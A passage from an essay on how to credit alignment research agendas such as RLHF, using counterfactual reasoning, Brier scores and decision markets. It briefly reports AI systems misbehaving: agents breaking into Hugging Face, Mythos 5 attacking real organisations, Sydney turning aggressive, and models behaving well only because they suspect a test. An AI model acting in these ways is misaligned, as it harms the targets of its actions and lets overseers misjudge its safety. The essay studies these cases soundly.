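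Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF gets half the credit, Habryka's figure for RLHF alone is 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's would be smaller than his 1 to 4 weeks, since he thought other differences mattered more than RLHF. He also made what he called a wild guess that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

### Can the contributions add up to more than the whole?

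A commenter objected to Christiano's argument about totals because contributions that depend on each other can add up to more than the whole. If two people start a company and neither would have done it without the other, each can claim credit for all of its value. Similarly, ChatGPT may have needed both RLHF and a better base model.

Christiano himself offered Habryka another defence. If many independent influences can each push investment up or down, they partly cancel out. For n influences of typical size s, the total typically varies by

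√n × s

If 100 independent influences each raise or lower the total by $10 billion, the total typically moves by √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, which is only ten times the effect of each one. So a long list of other causes doesn't rule out Habryka's figure, but it gives no reason to think that ChatGPT was one of the large causes.

### Credit for arriving early

If someone else would have built RLHF anyway, the agenda still deserves credit for the time it saved. Christiano makes this claim for his own work. He thinks it was valuable to build RLHF early so that people could start on the next problem, and to steer developers towards a cleaner method than the makeshift ones they might otherwise have used. As a formula,

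credit = (yearly benefit of the technique − yearly benefit of what people would have used instead) × years gained

Suppose a technique prevents 100 million harmful answers a year, and we count its effects over ten years:

| What would have happened without the agenda | Harmful answers the agenda prevented |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds the technique, and nothing else works | 1,000 million |
| Another lab builds it two years later, and nothing else works until then | 200 million |
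| Another lab builds it two years later, and a cruder method prevents 80 million a year until then | 40 million |

The technique is equally good in every row, but the agenda's credit falls by 96% from the first row to the last. Even a small chance that nobody else would have built the technique can raise the expected credit substantially. Suppose there was a 10% chance that developers would have relied on the cruder method for all ten years, in which case the agenda prevented 200 million harmful answers. The expected credit is then 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 200, or 56 million, which is 40% more than if the rival lab had been certain to succeed.

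Developing RLHF years earlier also matters less if nobody can use the extra time. Christiano says the most compelling argument against his work's impact is that most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. They seem to have started working only with stronger models, much later than he had expected. Researchers could have let someone else build RLHF and worked instead on ideas that were effective with smaller models.

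Working on RLHF early may also have brought dangerous AI closer. The extra time to prepare is then

extra time = time gained on the technique − time by which dangerous AI arrives sooner

If the agenda brought RLHF forward by two years and dangerous AI forward by 16 weeks (the top of Habryka's range for ChatGPT), people still gained about 20 months between the two.

Raemon, a commenter on Ngo's retrospective, argues that for this kind of work the extra time is closer to zero. AI companies have good reasons to solve problems that are easy to see, and will do so once something goes badly wrong, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whenever that moment comes, researchers will have about the same amount of time afterwards to use what they learn. Bringing it forward only takes away earlier years in which people could have worked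 on less visible problems. Another commenter replied that a company will fix a problem long before it is alarming enough to make the whole world pause, so nobody can count on having that time later.

### The charge that alignment researchers drove capabilities

Ngo thinks Christiano's defence is an example of a wider problem. He argues in his retrospective that alignment researchers played a major part in the past decade's advances in AI capability and justified this with claims about what would have happened otherwise.

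Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the push at OpenAI to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3. He justified this partly by arguing that alignment research needed language models good enough to discuss human values. Several alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, apparently because they accepted the argument that looking things up would make a model more honest. A former team member described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Irving's move to DeepMind helped turn the company towards large language models. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment.

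Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team told themselves someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. But the people most likely to release one were also nominally motivated by alignment, and also justified their work by saying someone else would do it.

For the reverse of the example with two founders, imagine three labs, each about to release a chatbot. If any one of them stops, the others release theirs a few months later, so each lab can truthfully say it made little difference. If all three stop, the delay might be several years. A commenter who disagrees with much of Ngo's argument still thinks the safety community as a whole may have sped up AI by as much as two to four years. This is consistent with Christiano's estimate of a few weeks, which is for one product and assumes everyone else carries on as before.

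Ngo also complains that because nobody can check what would have happened, people can choose whichever version of events makes their own work look good. He is especially critical of the idea of an overhang, a store of unused potential that could cause a sudden jump in capability later. Christiano had argued that if researchers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be more abrupt. According to Ngo, people used similar reasoning to defend speeding up almost anything they wanted to work on, and assumed that something else would slow progress down later. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing hardware. Ngo stopped believing this was Altman's real motive when he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

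Several commenters pointed out a sensible version of the overhang argument. If AI reaches a dangerous level sooner, the world will have less computing hardware at that point, so further progress may be slower. That could give people more time when they need it most. Whether this is worth the earlier danger depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

When someone appeals to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate, Ngo wants the community to treat the appeal as a rationalisation unless that person has shown a lot of integrity, for example by being willing to criticise an employer. Lukas, a commenter, agreed that such reasoning is difficult and often biased, but saw no good alternative. He would rather people did their best to estimate the effects of their choices than followed a rule that excluded a lot of useful work.

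Lukas has a point, because Ngo's argument also depends on counterfactuals. Saying that alignment researchers drove capabilities implies that capabilities would have advanced more slowly without them. Ngo accepts that he can't reliably judge whether the acceleration was bad for the world, and says his main concern is whether people who achieve the opposite of their stated goals should be trusted with power. A commenter also pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had praised an OpenAI paper from this line of work for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. Ngo said this moved him towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

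*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* questions whether the community could have changed course. It lists OpenAI's internal battles, including the failed attempt to remove Altman, and counts only two that the safety side won. It also notes that in July 2024 an open model from Meta was only one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's capability index, so rivals were ready to overtake any lab that slowed down. However, ChatGPT had already shown everyone what to build by then, so this is weak evidence about how fast Meta would have moved without ChatGPT.

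### Credit for holding back

Choosing not to develop a technique that can speed up dangerous AI could contribute to safety. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people who do this get almost no credit. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed how letting language models write out their thoughts could make them more capable, and how to make them better at acting as agents. They saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, published nothing about them, and worked on theory instead. For the next few years the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

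Kulveit also pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many admire for leaving OpenAI and warning about its conduct. Someone with even better foresight would never have joined, and almost nobody would have heard of them. Ngo replied that groups that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small.

Credit for holding back an idea is hard to give fairly, because anyone can claim to have held back a brilliant one. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of each idea, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets its author prove later what it said. Others replied that writing up an idea well enough to prove its worth takes a lot of work, and that having the idea is usually a small part of making an advance.

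Even genuine restraint may change little. One of the people who urged EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting now says it is unclear whether this made any difference. According to Amodei, Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it. OpenAI then released its own, and some commenters now wish Anthropic had gone first. By the same formula used for early credit, holding back an idea is worth only the delay it causes, which may be short if others are close to the same idea.

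### Capability as an effect of alignment work

So far, better models and alignment research have mostly appeared as rival explanations for the same progress. If RLHF helped make ChatGPT a success, and that success paid for larger models, then alignment research also caused some of the growth in capability.

This changes what a comparison between equally capable models can measure. In the earlier equation for a safety score, a was the effect of capability and b the effect of safety work. Capability now needs an equation of its own:

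capability = c × earlier safety work + other influences

With this in the earlier equation, one unit of safety work eventually changes the score by b + a × c, where b is its direct effect and a × c is its effect through more capable models. Suppose b is 10 points and c is 5. If capability improves the score, with a equal to 1, the full effect is 15 points. If capability worsens the score, with a equal to −3, the full effect is −5 points. Comparing models of equal capability gives 10 points in both cases.

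A developer can still use that comparison to decide whether to apply a technique to a model it already has. But the comparison leaves out part of an agenda's effect on the world, and that part could be good or bad. The sign of *a* also depends on which risk we care about, because some measures of safety improve with capability and others get worse.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, accepts that c is above zero. In his reply to Ngo, he says alignment progress will basically always speed up commercial AI, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, which suggests c isn't very large.

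Marks doesn't think this condemns the work, because its benefits have to be weighed too. Today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. Their written reasoning is fairly easy to monitor, and they can help with tasks that no program can grade. He also defends building RLHF before more ambitious methods. If debate had seemed to work, researchers would have needed an RLHF baseline to tell whether debate had added anything beyond the human feedback.

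Ngo replied that most of what has gone better than expected was luck. Marks agreed that luck has to be separated from the effects of safety work, but neither offered a way to measure the split.

### When capable models do the research

Advances in capabilities also contribute to alignment, because capable models can now do alignment research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

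More capable models deserve a good part of the credit for those methods, since weaker models couldn't have found them. But someone first had to identify the failures and find ways to measure them. Developers also had to train the agents to do as they were asked, so earlier alignment work contributed. If such agents become common, a new technique could come from an alignment agenda, from capability, or from an earlier technique that made the agents reliable enough to use.

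Marks's hopes depend on such a chain, in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. Every model in the chain has to be capable enough to help and aligned enough not to sabotage the work, so even a small improvement in today's models could be valuable later. Ngo objects that making a model better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. He thinks that if automated alignment researchers had existed a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

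The agents succeeded on problems with a score, where they could see which ideas worked. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth trying, and models have been much worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time.

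In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance, although it was among the most capable models available.

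## Scoring a prediction and scoring an agenda's impact

People who fund or join a research agenda are betting on what it will achieve, but the accuracy of their predictions doesn't measure the agenda's impact. A bystander could correctly predict the same success without contributing to it, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without affecting it.

### Two agendas with opposite records

The Brier score, which researchers use to check how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can also grade people's forecasts. For a single forecast, p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

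Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster's record is the average over many forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. (His own version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles the numbers below.) He wanted to stop forecasters from saying something they didn't believe because it would score better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is

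q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%. A scoring rule is called proper when forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

An agenda's impact is a different quantity:

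impact = P(success if pursued) − P(success if not pursued)

Here are two invented agendas, and we can assume that all the probabilities are accurate:

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of success if pursued | 90% | 20% |
| What happened | It succeeded | It failed |
| Brier score of the forecast | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Chance of success if not pursued | 85% | 2% |
| Impact | 0.05 | 0.18 |

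Agenda A succeeded and its forecast scored better, but pursuing it made less difference. If researchers pursued 100 agendas like A, about 90 would succeed, and 85 would have succeeded anyway. If they pursued 100 like B, about 20 would succeed, and 2 would have succeeded anyway. Pursuing the agendas like B therefore adds 18 successes, compared with 5 for those like A, so if all successes are worth the same, B was the better bet even though it failed.

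The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it is calculated without the chance of success in the agenda's absence. If that chance had been 5% for agenda A instead of 85%, agenda A's impact would have been 0.85, and the score would still be 0.01. Brier already knew a version of this complaint from critics of forecast grading, who had long argued that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful.

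### Why nobody can grade the missing branch

To grade an impact estimate as we grade a forecast, we would need to see what happened with the agenda and what happened without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes the effect of a treatment t, compared with a control c, on a single case u as

effect = Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Y_t(u) is the outcome for case u with the treatment, and Y_c(u) is its outcome with the control. We can observe one of them but never both, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can't observe how the same child would have done that year on the old one.

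There are two ways around the problem, and both need assumptions that we can't fully test. One is to assume that two cases are alike, or that one case would respond the same way at different times. This works well for alignment techniques because a developer can make identical copies of a base model and train them differently. The other is to estimate an average effect over many cases, for example by assigning the treatment at random. Neither helps much with an agenda like the one that produced RLHF, because the case is the whole history of the field, which happened only once.

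Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "If not pursued" could mean that the same researchers worked on something else while rivals kept working on the idea, or that nobody worked on it. The 85% for agenda A might be right under the first meaning and far too high under the second. Much of the argument over whether others would have built RLHF anyway depends on which meaning people have in mind.

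Comparing agendas that people pursued with ones they didn't can overstate the impact of having an agenda, because people choose agendas that look promising. Suppose there are 100 alignment problems. Fifty are easy, each with an 80% chance of being solved, and fifty are hard, each with a 10% chance. Suppose a dedicated agenda doesn't change these chances. Funders prefer promising problems, so they back agendas for 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. On average, 66% of the problems with an agenda are solved, compared with 24% of those without one.

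A forecaster could give those two probabilities and be perfectly calibrated. Subtracting one from the other would suggest an impact of 42 percentage points, when the true impact is zero. The forecaster has estimated P(success | pursued), the chance of success given that we see people pursuing the agenda. A funder needs P(success | do(pursue)), the chance of success if someone steps in and makes people pursue it. If funders had decided by lot, the expected success rate would have been 45% in both groups.

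### Paying experts to forecast both branches

Some economists and computer scientists have tried to get the missing forecast from betting markets. The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in 1999 and tells some of the history in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). A decision maker opens one market for each option, and people bet on what will happen if that option is chosen. The decision maker then uses the prices to pick an option and cancels the bets on the others. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

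Cancelling bets on the option not chosen can give an expert a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two programmers, here called X and Y. The markets put the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% for X and 80% for Y. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn money only by correcting X's price, and only if the manager hires X. The expert therefore has an incentive to pretend that Y is incompetent, push Y's price below 70%, and collect the winnings when the manager hires X, the worse programmer.

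Othman and Sandholm formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for everyone who bets. Chen and colleagues proved a broader result, that strict incentives for honesty are possible if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. This is because if a manager will certainly not hire Y, no result will contradict a false forecast about Y, so the forecaster isn't penalised for lying.

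Their solution is to choose partly at random and adjust the payments:

payment = ordinary score of the forecast / probability of the option chosen

A funder could choose between two agendas at random, giving the better-looking one a 95% chance and the other a 5% chance. The funder would then multiply the experts' payments by about 1.05 if the favourite is chosen and by 20 if the other is. Since 0.95 × 1.05 and 0.05 × 20 both come to about 1, each forecast counts equally towards an expert's expected payment, and no expert gains by steering the decision.

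To get honest forecasts, the funder must therefore sometimes back the agenda that looks worse. Making this rarer raises the amount the funder might have to pay. At a 1% chance, the multiplier is 100, and the possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The guarantee of honesty also covers only one forecast at a time, because someone who bets repeatedly might mislead the others early on and profit from their mistakes later.

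Chen and colleagues also assume that experts have no interest in the decision beyond their winnings. This would be hard to meet in alignment funding, because the people who know most about an agenda usually work on it. A researcher whose salary depends on the funder's choice may accept a small loss on the market to influence that choice.

Even so, a funder could draw lots among proposals that it rates about equally, with little loss. After enough rounds, it could estimate the average effect of funding such proposals by comparing the winners' results with the losers', provided the losers didn't get the money elsewhere. This would provide little evidence about the agendas that people argue over most, because nobody assigned those at random.

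### The argument over two coins

People still disagree about how much this undermines conditional markets. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that such markets give conditional probabilities when decisions need causal ones. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. A market on whether someone will die, conditional on a high vitamin D level, would reflect those differences as well as any effect of vitamin D. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same general point in 2015.

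Dynomight used two coins to show that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, even though nothing else could then influence the choice. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

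Coin A is the better choice, but coin B's contracts are worth more if the truth may come out before the market closes. A buyer who pays 80 cents for B makes 20 cents if it is the heads kind. If it is the tails kind, the price collapses, nobody flips it, and the buyer gets the 80 cents back. Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can fix this in general as long as the organiser cancels the bets when the price is too low, because beliefs about what would happen in the cancelled cases never affect what anyone earns.

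Bolton Bailey then ran the experiment with a real market, revealing the nature of coin B a day before the market closed. Bettors had pushed B's price far above A's, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. The prices were corrected after the reveal, by the time the market closed.

Hanson accepts that the early prices are badly biased, and that they would stay biased to the end in a variant where the secret might come out at any moment. But he thinks the flaw is minor because it arises only when people set the price, then new information arrives, and then someone decides. A decision maker can avoid this by letting insiders trade and announcing the decision's timing just beforehand. If the timing is uncertain, a new market can open before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. Making decisions at random also avoids the problem.

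Dynomight and Hanson disagree less than their titles suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, treated as one piece of observational evidence, and says the flaw can be fixed, with trade-offs. *Decision Selection Bias*, another of Hanson's posts, says that decision makers want causal estimates and that decision markets give conditional ones. They still disagree about how often real decisions follow the harmful order.

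Alignment funders commonly pay for a pilot and continue only if it goes well. Suppose half of all pilots go well, and that with full funding an agenda succeeds 80% of the time after a good pilot and 10% of the time after a bad one. A forecast made before the pilot, conditional on full funding, should be 80%, because only agendas with good pilots get full funding. If the funder committed to full funding from the start, the chance of success would be 45%. Supporters can honestly quote the 80%, but the 45% is the right number for judging what the commitment would achieve.

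AI forecasters may make causal estimates easier to produce. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. He suggests that an AI could forecast many combinations of circumstances, so that we can compare forecasts that differ only in the decision. At least one company is trying something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

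The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, to check forecasts of a decision's effects. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the outcomes. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, so a forecaster who can't separate causes from correlations in Freeciv shouldn't be trusted to do it for research agendas. Small training experiments allow a similar test in alignment, because researchers can run them with and without a technique. Someone who repeatedly predicted those differences well would earn some trust in cases where only one outcome can ever be observed.

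### When capability outruns the forecast

Most alignment forecasts include an unstated forecast about capability. By his own account, Christiano expected debate, and methods that break a task into smaller parts for people or models to handle, to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. The methods needed models about a hundred times larger.

A forecast that gives only a date can hide a large error about what a technique requires. Suppose that models grow tenfold every two years, and a forecaster predicts that a technique will work in two years because he thinks it needs models ten times larger than today's. If it really needs models a thousand times larger, it will take six years, and the forecaster will look far too optimistic. But if growth speeds up and models become a thousand times larger in two years, the forecast will come true on schedule,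 even though the forecaster underestimated the required size by a factor of a hundred.

AI capabilities have improved faster than most forecasters expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, and models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds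 of important open problems.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, and slightly too high on a coding test. But they expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half.

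Surprises about capability can reverse the ranking of two alignment forecasters. Suppose both think there is an 80% chance that capability will grow slowly and a 20% chance that it will grow fast. One thinks a technique works better on more capable models, and the other thinks it works worse. Capability then grows fast, and the technique succeeds:

| | Thinks it works better on capable models | Thinks it works worse on capable models |
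|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if growth is slow | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of success if growth is fast | 90% | 30% |
| Overall forecast | 42% | 78% |
| Brier score of the overall forecast | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Brier score of the forecast for fast growth | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The person who misunderstood the technique scores much better on the overall forecast. In the bottom row, we correct for this by scoring only what each person predicted for the scenario that occurred. Few people who made alignment forecasts a few years ago wrote down enough for us to score them this way now.

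### Right for the wrong reason

A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it happens, whatever their reasoning. That is fair if we only want to know whose forecasts to trust, because bad reasoning usually leads to worse scores over hundreds of forecasts. Few forecasts about alignment have clearly come true or failed, so luck can still have a large effect on the scores, and we have to look at the reasoning as well.

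Dalrymple's old reason for not worrying about AI, for example, was that minds are naturally drawn towards something worth valuing. If AI turns out well because developers trained models on human writing and then worked hard on their behaviour, he will have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. People who relied on his reason might then stop doing that work.

A forecast can also have sound reasoning but wrong numbers. In 2025 Todd argued that the four main drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have, but he underestimated the rate. He had assumed something halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a curve like this, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who had guessed higher numbers at random would have scored better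 but learned nothing. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

Epoch AI could make similar judgements because a few dozen people in the survey had explained their forecasts. Some who forecast too low a score on the cybersecurity test had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they would look alarming, so they misjudged what companies would publish more than what models could do. On the coding test, people gave reasons for fast progress that Epoch's reviewer thought were broadly right, but their forecasts were still too high.

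A correct forecast supports the theory behind it only to the extent that rival theories made the result less likely. Suppose an agenda's theory gives a 90% chance that the next model passes a safety test, and a rival theory, which attributes all progress to better base models, gives 85%. If the model passes, someone who thought the two theories equally likely should raise their confidence in the agenda's theory from 50% to about 51%. If the rival theory had given only a 10% chance, the same result should raise it to 90%. The forecast deserves credit for accuracy in both cases, but it is strong evidence for the agenda's theory only in the second.

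### Failures that count and successes that don't

Some people complain that alignment pessimists learn only from bad news. When Microsoft's Sydney chatbot became aggressive in 2023, many people took it as evidence that AI minds were strange and hard to control. Later chatbots mostly didn't behave like that, and few of the same people said this made them less worried.

Probability theory supports part of the complaint. If a failure would make someone more worried, its absence has to make them less worried, at least a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. They also think a new chatbot has a 50% chance of failing badly if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. After a failure, they should put the chance that alignment is hard at 68%. After a success, they should put it at 19%. A success shifts their estimate less than a failure would because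 they expected it, but several successes in a row would add up.

Pessimists can reply that they never expected today's models to fail, because the hard part comes when AI is more capable than its overseers. On that view, today's models would probably behave well whether or not alignment is hard, so their good behaviour is hardly evidence. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it also has to treat Sydney's misbehaviour as weak evidence. Such failures can count for more only if they are more likely when alignment is hard, and pessimists who believed that should have said so before the chatbot came out.

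Likewise, optimists who counted years of polite chatbots as good news should count Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations as bad news. Successes may also be weaker evidence than they appear. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested will pass whether alignment is easy or hard, so the probability of a pass differs less between the two cases and the update should be smaller.

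### Writing a forecast that can bear on credit

A forecast can help assign credit if it predicts the difference between two conditions that researchers will actually test. Researchers can't rerun the history of an agenda, but they can compare a technique with a baseline on the same model. A forecaster can assign probabilities to possible sizes of the difference, and researchers can grade the forecast with an ordinary Brier score.

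Such a forecast has to name in advance the model's capability level, the baseline, the measure, and the mechanism that is supposed to produce the result. Without a named capability level, the forecast also depends on how fast AI progresses. The baseline should be the best method people would otherwise use, because almost anything beats an untrained model. The mechanism should have a consequence that researchers can check separately, so they can tell if the forecast was right for the wrong reason.

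Choosing the measure takes the most care. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, each technical question named a benchmark and gave the current score, which made it easy to grade. The revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but part of that figure was months out of date, and the true total was about $6.4 billion. Nobody could settle another question, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category. A forecaster should record the starting value and its date, and choose a measure that no company can withdraw.

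Take a vague forecast of the kind that people often make about debate: "Debate will help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do." Almost any result could count for it or against it. Here is one way to rewrite it, with invented numbers:

| Part | Rewritten forecast |
|---|---|
| Capability level | The first public model to score at least 10 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If none does by the end of 2029, the forecast is void. |
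| Baseline | The same model advises the same judges without an opponent, and the judges get the same amount of time. |
| Measure | The share of 1,000 unpublished questions that judges get right when they can't check the answers themselves. Researchers assign questions to the two methods at random. Debate succeeds if it wins by at least 10 percentage points. |
| Mechanism | The opponent exposes false claims. The gain should come mainly from questions where the adviser is wrong, and should mostly disappear if the opponent's objections are swapped for ones about other questions. |
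| Forecast | 60% that a published test shows this within a year of the model's release. |
| Forecast without the agenda | 45% that one would appear in the same period if today's debate researchers had all worked on something else. |

The 60% is straightforward to grade. The 45% can never be scored, because it describes a scenario that won't happen, but by stating it the forecaster commits to an impact of 0.15 before anyone knows how debate turned out. Neither supporters nor critics can revise that impact afterwards by changing their minds about whether others would have thought of debate.

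Suppose debate wins by 12 points, but wins by nearly as much when the objections are about other questions. The forecaster was on the right side of 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.16. But the objections probably just made the judges read more slowly, and a note telling them to take their time might have worked as well.
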